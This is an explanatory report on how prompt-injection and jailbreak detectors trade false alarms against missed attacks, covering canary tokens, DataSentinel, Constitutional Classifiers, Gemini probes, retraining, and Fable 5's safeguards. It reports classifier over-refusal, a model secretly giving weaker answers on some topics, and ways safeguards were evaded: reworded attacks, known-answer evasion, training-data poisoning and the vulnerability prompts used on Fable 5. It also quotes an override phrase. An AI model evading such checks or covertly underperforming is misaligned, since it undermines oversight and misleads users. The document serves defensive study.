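Detecting attacks after training only on harmless examples is a case of out-of-distribution detection, recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines the task as learnable if some training method, given enough harmless examples, performs as close as desired to the best detector in a chosen family. The method must do so for every combination of harmless and unfamiliar data that the developer considers possible.

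This is difficult even when attackers and harmless users never send the same thing. Suppose there are two million kinds of email, and a coin toss decides for each kind whether only harmless users or only attackers send it. The roughly one million harmless kinds are equally common. A developer with 100,000 harmless examples has seen at most about 10% of these kinds, and the examples provide no information about the rest. A detector that flags every kind missing from the examples has an FPR of about 90%, and one that allows them all misses every attack. More examples would help, but any number of them would be too few if the email were varied enough.

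Fang and colleagues prove that the task is not learnable under any of these conditions:

- The developer can't rule out any combination of harmless and unfamiliar data. This holds for every family of detectors that can give both answers.
- Harmless and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and the family includes both a detector that never flags a harmless input and one that never misses an unfamiliar one. (Flagging nothing and flagging everything would do.) The best compromise then depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which harmless examples can't reveal.
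- The inputs never overlap, but the developer knows nothing else about them, and the family has limited complexity. For every input, the family must include a detector that flags it, and there must be no limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept.

For a standard type of neural network and data without overlap, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The two million kinds of email also meet it, but the developer would need to see nearly all the harmless ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC.

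*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a detector given enough harmless examples can catch every attack and rarely raise false alarms, if every attack is more than a known distance τ from every harmless input. The detector accepts an input only if it is within τ of a harmless example, and flags everything else. It never misses an attack, because no attack is that close. False alarms are common at first but become rarer as examples fill the space that harmless inputs occupy. If that space has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

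Attackers have no reason to keep such a distance. An adversarial example is designed to be only a few brightness levels away from a harmless photograph, so τ would have to be tiny and the number of examples enormous. The distance may be larger among a network's activations, which is the aim of U-CAN's training. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods work because real data happen to have convenient properties. This explanation is plausible for inputs such as a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, but an attacker can look for inputs that lack those properties.

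### Exact matching

An operator can avoid flagging unusual harmless inputs by flagging only exact copies of known attacks. This requires a list of past attacks but no training. The detector usually stores a fingerprint of each attack, a number that a hash function calculates from the text. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a given harmless text matches a given attack by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

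Accidental matches are therefore not a practical concern, but false alarms can still occur when people ask about a famous jailbreak or when an operator adds a harmless text to the list by mistake. A short entry such as "ignore the above" is also much more likely to appear in innocent use than a 500-word jailbreak.

Changing one character of an attack changes its fingerprint, so the detector misses the altered version. Matching on the whole prompt would miss even the unaltered Dev Mode v2 template from 2023, because it has a slot for the user's question and each question produces a different text. The detector can instead search for the fixed part of the template and ignore capitals and spacing, but it still misses any rewording. If 40 of 100 attacks are exact copies of listed prompts, exact matching catches those 40, but it catches none of them once attackers reword them.

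### Canary tokens

A canary token is a secret random string that an operator plants where no legitimate output should repeat it. For example, a developer can put one in a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, and search every reply for it. An operator could also put one in a file of fake passwords that no employee needs to open. If the string appears in a message leaving the company, something has read the file.

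The chance of producing the string by accident is easy to calculate. A 128-bit string, which takes 32 characters to write in the usual hexadecimal notation, is one of

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possibilities. If a collection of texts has *m* positions where the string could start, the chance that it appears anywhere by coincidence is at most *m* / 2¹²⁸. Suppose a chatbot writes a billion replies a day for ten years, each with 10,000 such positions. That makes about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ positions, and the chance of even one accidental match is about 1 in 10²².

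This bound is much stronger than one from a test or a conformal threshold. It doesn't assume that future traffic resembles past traffic, because the randomness is in the string. It requires only that the string was chosen at random and that whatever wrote the text had no access to it. An alarm therefore almost certainly means that the string has leaked, but it doesn't prove that an attacker was responsible. Harmless causes include:

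- An administrator tests the alarm or opens the file of fake passwords.
- A software fault prints the system prompt in a reply.
- A backup program or search index copies the file.
- A curious user asks the chatbot for its instructions and gets them, if the operator doesn't count that as an attack.
- A faulty random number generator gives the same string to two systems.

If events like these happen once in ten million harmless requests, the FPR is one in ten million. That is still far higher than the chance of a coincidence, so the length of the string has almost no effect on the real FPR. An operator can lower the FPR by keeping administrators and backup programs away from the canary or by leaving their activity out of the search.

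A canary string detects only attacks that make the model reveal it. If 50 of 1,000 attacks make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the canary's detection rate is at most 5%. It doesn't catch an injection that makes an email assistant send spam, since the spam doesn't contain the string. It also misses leaks in which the model translates or encodes the string, unless the search covers that encoding.

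A reply that contains the system prompt also contains the canary, whether the attacker used Dev Mode v2 or a new method, so a new technique doesn't by itself lower the detection rate. The rate falls if attackers stop pursuing whatever the canary protects. The canary appears only after the attack has worked on the model, but the operator can still block the reply if the search runs before anyone receives it.

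### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection also uses a secret string, but it raises an alarm when the string is missing. Before an application processes a text, such as a web page, the detector gives the text to a separate language model with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore what follows. If the reply contains the key, the text passes. The detector treats a missing key as a sign that the model followed an instruction hidden in the text, and flags the text as a prompt injection. The basic method needs no examples of attacks.

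The random key makes it unlikely that a hijacked model will produce the key by accident, which would be a missed attack. With seven random capital letters, there are about 8 billion possible keys. The random key provides no guarantee against false alarms, which happen when the model fails to repeat the key after reading a harmless text. How often that happens depends on the model and the text.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, measured this on 100 harmless texts for each of seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. Basic known-answer detection flagged between 1% and 10% of the texts, depending on the task, or 52 of the 700 overall (7.4%). They then developed DataSentinel, which trains the detecting model to be easier to hijack, so that it forgets the key more readily when a text contains an injection. Training alternates between two steps:

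1. Search for wording that makes an injection work on the application's model while the detecting model still repeats the key.
2. Adjust the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key after these injections but still repeats it after harmless texts.

DataSentinel trains on attacks that it generates itself. It flagged one of the 700 harmless texts, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on its false-positive rate (FPR) for such texts, and it missed at most 7% of the injections in any test of existing attacks. The main version used Mistral 7B as the detecting model, and the average FPR rose to 3% with Llama 2 7B.

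The method is weaker when the attacker doesn't need to change the task. In the researchers' tests against attacks designed to evade detection, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks when both the application and the attacker wanted a sentiment rating, and at most 6% for the other tasks. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) later showed that an attacker who knows about known-answer detection can evade it, with detection rates as low as 1.5%.

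The low FPR did not carry over to every kind of harmless text either. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, DataSentinel was one of the two best text detectors and had consistently low FPRs. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested it on long documents, with very different results:

| Detector | FPR, paper reviews | Detection, paper reviews | FPR, résumés | Detection, résumés |
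|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 97% | 35% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 4% | 38% | 0% | 58% |
| PIShield | 0% | 66% | 0% | 55% |
| EVD, a small embedding classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DataSentinel detected every attack, but it also flagged practically every document, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from clean text. Its false-positive rate was 77% on emails and 54% on code. EVD had no false positives because it flagged nothing.

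A likely reason is that a long document puts thousands of words between the instruction to repeat the key and the model's reply, making the model more likely to fail to repeat it. DataSentinel's training may make this worse, since it rewarded the model for being easily distracted and used short news texts as harmless examples. But length can't be the only cause, because DataSentinel also had a high FPR on the short questions to the recipe assistant in the PVDetector study.

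## Detectors combined in stages

Some operators, including Anthropic and Google, combine two or more detectors. Blocking an input only when every detector flags it lowers both the false-positive rate (FPR) and the detection rate, while blocking it when any detector flags it raises both.

### Requiring both flags or accepting either

Suppose that detectors A and B must both flag an input before the operator blocks it. A harmless input then causes a false alarm only if A flags it and B agrees, so

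combined FPR = (A's FPR) × (share of A's false alarms that B also flags).

The detection rate follows the same rule, with attacks in place of harmless inputs. The share in the second bracket equals B's ordinary FPR, which covers all harmless inputs, only if the detectors make their errors independently.

If a flag from either detector is enough,

combined FPR = (A's FPR) + (B's FPR) − (share of harmless inputs that both flag).

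Suppose A and B each have an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, 1% × 1% = 0.01% of harmless inputs and 90% × 90% = 81% of attacks trigger both.

Now suppose 2% of harmless requests are about computer security, and each detector flags a random half of those and no others. Each still has an FPR of 1%, but a quarter of the security requests, or 0.5% of harmless traffic, trigger both detectors. Also suppose 80% of attacks use a well-known technique that both detectors always catch, and each detector catches a random half of the rest. Each still detects 90% of attacks.

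| | One detector | Both must flag, independent | Both must flag, correlated | Either may flag, independent | Either may flag, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 81% | 85% | 99% | 95% |

An operator who multiplied the two FPRs would expect 100 false alarms per million harmless requests but would get 5,000. Correlated errors are likely in practice, because developers often train detectors on similar data and the same security vocabulary can mislead all of them.

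Testing the combined system avoids this mistake, but it takes many harmless inputs. If A and B never both flag any of 1,000 harmless inputs, the combined FPR is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which doesn't show that it is as low as 0.01%. It takes less work to collect harmless inputs that A has already flagged and run B on those. If B flags none of 3,000, then with the same confidence it flags less than 0.1% of A's false alarms. If A's own FPR is 1%, the combined FPR is then below 0.001%.

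Requiring both detectors to flag an input is risky when attackers use a new technique. If detector A catches only 40% of the new attacks, the combined system can't catch more than 40%, however good detector B is.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system with two detectors, either of which could block. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's reply as the model writes it. Both are language models trained on artificial examples, which the researchers generated from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block.

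The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the whole system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the FPR on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Because the limits applied to the whole system, they didn't have to assume anything about how the two detectors' errors overlapped.

On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chatbot service, Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's post about the study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rise was not statistically significant. The model also refuses some requests without any classifier, which makes a small rise harder to distinguish from chance. But a nonsignificant result isn't evidence that there was no rise. The classifiers can only add refusals,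 so 0.38 points is a better estimate, and it would mean 3,800 more refusals per million conversations.

The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The classifier that checks replies did better on attempts that used techniques absent from the training data than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest this happened because the techniques were new only to the classifier that checks requests, and because they often weakened the model's replies in ways that may have looked suspicious.

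The researchers also paid outsiders to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so this result doesn't apply to the version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, the model alone complied with about 14%. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier cut it to 0.5%. The reply classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the request classifier. Its detection rate on all the attacks might have been higher or lower, so the figures don't show whether the two classifiers miss attacks independently.

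In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one entry was a successful universal jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Some attacks on the first system worked because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This made the system harder to break but increased the classifiers' computation by 50%.

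Putting a smaller classifier in front reduces the computation needed. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that decides whether to block them. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the protected model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

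The cost of such a system per exchange is

cost = (cost of screening) + (share passed on) × (cost of the larger classifier).

The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the two-classifier version used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers this to about 0.055. That is an eightfold reduction from the two-classifier version and about a fortyfold reduction from the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute is roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

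The probe scores the exchange at every token, so a single high score could end a harmless reply. To prevent this, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and heavily penalised confident false alarms.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's raw score (55%) and the larger classifier's (45%), so a sufficiently extreme score from either can outweigh the other. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people had tried to break the safeguards, a probe combined with a classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. But the researchers measured that correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show how much the false alarms overlap. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless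 scientific requests.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
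| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the third, they set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. They used the same 0.1% limit in the experiments with probes, but give no such figure for the final system. On live traffic, the exchange classifier's refusal rate was less than half its rate on WildChat.

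The table also shows that multiplying the stages' rates can be misleading. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic. Adding a screening stage that passes on 10% of traffic would lower the refusal rate to about 0.004% if the two stages flagged exchanges independently. The actual rate with screening was 0.036%. The larger classifiers in the two systems were different models, which may explain some of this discrepancy. But the researchers also wanted some overlap, because a screening stage should pass on nearly everything that the larger classifier would block.

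In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few for a firm ranking. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average and, if attempts were independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The paid programme also found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

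### What a flag rate of 0.05% implies

The final system's 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live exchanges without blocking any. The rate includes flagged attacks as well as false alarms.

With a million exchanges a day, the probe would send about 55,000 to the next stage, and the system would flag 500. If none of those 500 were attacks, the FPR would be 0.05%. If 100 were attacks, the other 400 would be false alarms and the FPR would be about 0.04%. The true rate could be much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report reviewing the flagged exchanges.

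Anthropic describes the same figure as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", which would be accurate only if nearly all the flags were false alarms. The company also calls it an 87% drop from the original system, using as its baseline the 0.38-point rise measured on 5,000 conversations a year earlier. The drop is only about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one, though differences in traffic may explain that.

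### Google's probes on unfamiliar data

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well probes work on kinds of data absent from their training. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them without any of these:

- long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens and consisting mostly of computer code
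- harmful requests placed in similarly long prompts
- harmful requests disguised with published jailbreaks
- harmful requests that another Gemini model had reworded to hide their purpose

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to judge each request. The short prompts are of kinds the probes had trained on.

| Detector | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
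|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe using only the highest token scores | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, average of ten tokens at a time | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

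The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, which puts its FPR on such prompts below 0.37% if the prompts are independent, but it missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. It weights some tokens more than others, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh a short attack. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain a few tokens that score high by chance. The selected probe averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, much as a windowed perplexity filter does.

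Better design solved most of the problem with long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about equally well, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither approach fixed the problem with reworded attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, but only 2.4% of the published jailbreaks. Its training data included neither kind of attack.

Reducing false alarms increased the number of missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues chose probes and thresholds by a rule that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the selected design's FPR on short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%. But it missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6%, and 69.6% of reworded attacks, up from 42.5%.

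### Two thresholds instead of one

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system allows a prompt that scores below the lower threshold and flags one that scores above the upper threshold. Gemini judges only the prompts in between. The FPR is therefore

FPR = (share of harmless prompts above the upper threshold) + (share in between) × (Gemini's FPR on those).

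As a hypothetical example, if 0.02% of harmless prompts score above the upper threshold, 3% score between the two thresholds, and Gemini flags 1% of that 3%, the FPR is 0.02% + 0.03% = 0.05%. Even if Gemini flagged no harmless prompts, the FPR would still be 0.02%, because Gemini doesn't check prompts that score above the upper threshold. Anthropic's system has no upper threshold for its probe, so the larger classifier can overrule even a very high score.

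The combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost. The paper gives two different figures for the share of prompts Gemini judged in the lowest-error version, 8% and about 3%. The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers picked the best settings from results on the test data. Overall error combines both kinds of mistake, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it doesn't show how much each kind changed.

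Two thresholds help only if the probe's mistakes tend to have intermediate scores. Shire and Kim's injection detectors gave very high scores to most of their false alarms, and the detectors that Biswas tested gave scores near zero to the attacks they missed. A second detector that judged only inputs with intermediate scores would have corrected few of these errors.

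## Retraining and retuning after new attacks appear

A new attack doesn't change the false-positive rate (FPR) by itself, but the operator's response can. Lowering the threshold or retraining the detector can make it flag harmless inputs that it used to pass.

Lowering the threshold is quicker, but it affects every kind of input. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detector scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for harmless inputs, 4.5 for familiar attacks, and 2.5 for a new jailbreak. The operator starts with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and lowers the threshold until the detector catches 80% of the new attacks.

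| | Threshold 3.09 | Threshold 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks caught | 28% | 80% |
| Familiar attacks caught | 92% | 99.8% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 4.9% |

For every million harmless requests, the number of false alarms rises from 1,000 to about 49,000.

Retraining can do better, because it can raise the scores of the new attacks without changing most other scores. But it may raise the scores of harmless inputs that resemble the attacks. Suppose the new jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a debugging task, and the retrained detector flags 5% of harmless debugging requests, none of which it flagged before. If those requests make up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall FPR rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

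The operator can raise the threshold to bring the FPR back down, but the detector may then miss attacks it used to catch. This happened when Tehabsim and colleagues gave MTK examples of a jailbreak family it had missed.

### The update cycle

A full update has five steps:

1. Find an attack that the detector missed.
2. Generate variants of it, so that the detector doesn't learn only one wording.
3. Retrain the detector on the variants together with older attacks and harmless inputs, including harmless inputs that resemble the new attack.
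4. Reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic that the detector hasn't trained on.
5. Measure the FPR and the detection rate again on fresh data.

Missed attacks raise no alarm, so the operator needs another way to find them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to find new jailbreaks and identify false positives. It later opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks.

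Resetting the threshold is difficult because nobody has labelled the recent traffic. An operator who flags the highest-scoring 0.1% of all traffic sets the threshold too high if some of that traffic consists of attacks. Piet and colleagues found a rate of one jailbreak per 365 prompts in WildChat. At that rate, even a detector that scored every jailbreak above every harmless prompt would catch only about 36% of the jailbreaks. If the operator instead first removes everything the old detector flagged, the harmless inputs with the highest scores are removed too, so the new threshold is likely to be too low and the FPR higher than intended.

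The final measurement has to cover every older attack family as well as the new one. Frequent updates also create more chances for error. An operator who updates weekly and calculates a 95% upper bound on the FPR each time will have 52 bounds a year, and on average up to 2.6 of them will be below the true FPR.

### Rapid Response

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rapid Response, a method that lets a classifier learn from a few examples of a new jailbreak. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. First, a person or an automatic check of the model's replies finds a jailbreak that got past the classifier. A separate language model then paraphrases the jailbreak several times, and the operator trains the next version of the classifier on the paraphrases. Anthropic has adopted the method in its AI Safety Level 3 protections, and OpenAI has proposed a similar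 one for agents.

Paraphrasing an attack changes its wording but keeps its technique. Training a classifier on paraphrases should therefore help most with rewordings of the same jailbreak, and testing it on other paraphrases doesn't show whether it can detect other techniques.

Huang and colleagues ran their own version with 900 jailbreaks from three attack methods. They retrained Llama Guard 4 on about 3,000 examples made from these jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless WildChat prompts, until it classified at least 90% of the validation examples from each method correctly. An ordinary update left the FPR at about 0% on exam questions in five formats, so retraining doesn't have to cause false alarms. But exam questions look nothing like jailbreaks, and an update is most likely to cause false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The researchers also found that an attacker who poisons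 the training data can make the retrained classifier flag harmless queries.

### Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining every week normally means paying people to label new prompts. Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could label them itself.

The researchers needed data with dates, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. To simulate what attackers might have sent, they built 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a jailbreak-sharing website whose archived copies showed how many votes each exploit had at different times. They drew ten exploits for each day, giving equal weight to novices, who favour the exploits with the most votes, and experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. They then added a different harmful request to each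 exploit. The other 900 jailbreaks came from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites.

The detector was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When the researchers trained it on the first month and never updated it, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then tried self-labelling:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts that people have labelled.
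2. Use the detector to label the following week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, and retrain.
4. Repeat with the new detector each week.

| Retraining | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, self-labelling cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3% and did as well as human labels. The comparison holds the FPR fixed, so it doesn't show how much the FPR would have changed if an operator had kept the same threshold through all the updates.

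Piet and colleagues attribute the success to jailbreaks changing slowly. Each week's were similar enough to earlier ones that the existing detector labelled nearly all of them correctly. The dataset probably helped, because its 3,000 jailbreaks were drawn from 76 exploits. Each exploit appears about 39 times on average, so the detector was repeatedly tested on templates it had already been trained on. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't write jailbreaks to avoid the detector.

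### When self-labelling reinforces errors

If the detector misses a new jailbreak, self-labelling adds it to the training data as a harmless prompt, and the next version learns to give similar jailbreaks lower scores. A false alarm is added as an attack, so the next version learns to flag more harmless prompts like it. Nobody checks the labels, so both kinds of error can grow from week to week.

Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with little human-labelled data or retrained less often. These are the detection rates at an FPR of 0.3%:

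| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The detector that retrained weekly on its own labels couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1% when it started with only a week of labelled data. Results with human labels were almost the same in every row, so the problem was the quality of the detector's labels. At an FPR of 1%, the same detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining. That difference could be due to chance, because Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, and in their main experiment the result without retraining had a margin of error of two percentage points even over ten runs.

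Detection also fell when the researchers tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about. At an FPR of 1%, it dropped from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so training on them alone raises the proportion of wrong labels in the training data.

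The self-labelled detector does worse when attacks change abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated attacks that weren't in its data, AutoDAN and GCG (an optimisation attack that adds a suffix to the prompt). It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. If these had arrived in live traffic, self-labelling would have labelled about nine in ten of them as harmless.

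To find such attacks, the researchers built a separate system, active monitoring, that looks for a jailbreak's effect. It examines only prompts whose replies a moderation tool rated harmful. A language model separates the exploit from the request, and the system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system flags the exploit.

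Active monitoring caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts without training on either. On the main data, it caught 81.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, and 95.9% of those that produced a harmful reply. Piet and colleagues think this FPR may be too high for automatic retraining, but suggest that analysts could use the system to discover new attacks. If jailbreaks were as common as in WildChat, the analysts would see four to five false alarms for every jailbreak. They could reasonably review that many while looking for new techniques, but it is far too many errors for automatic blocking.

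### Fable 5 from launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said the model's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic made the safeguards cover most biology and chemistry requests so that it could release the model sooner.

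Anthropic's evidence about missed attacks came from attempts to break the safeguards. Outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the miss rate from this result.

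Users ran into false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model. The same question soon received a normal answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

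Making a safeguard visible to users can also lead to more false alarms, according to Anthropic. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, but made it visible after strong criticism. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that it could target a hidden safeguard narrowly, with very few false positives, while a visible one has to be more robust because users can probe it. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats".

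On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier on this behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The 99% detection rate is for one technique that the developers already knew about, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect other ways around it.

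Whether the extra false alarms were worth it depends on how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. If so, blocking it on Fable 5 gave little direct protection. The argument for blocking it anyway is that Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a technique that gets those requests through might be a step towards something worse. According to Anthropic, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

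### Narrower safeguards from August onwards

Anthropic next reduced false alarms in biology by rewriting the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retraining the classifier on new data created from those rules. Anthropic announced on 7 August that, in its tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the change. Some subjects still triggered the switch, including virology, toxicology and molecular design.

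The August announcement gives no detection rate. It says only that Anthropic checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could serve either good or harmful ends. The 85% drop in flags doesn't determine the detection rate either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier used to flag 1,000 requests a day, including 20 of the 25 real attacks, and now flags 150. If those 150 include the same 20 attacks, the detection rate is still 80%. If they include only 5 of the attacks, it has fallen to 20%.

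Later versions reduced false positives further. When Fable 5.1 was released in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A wider margin would normally increase false positives, so other changes must have more than offset it.

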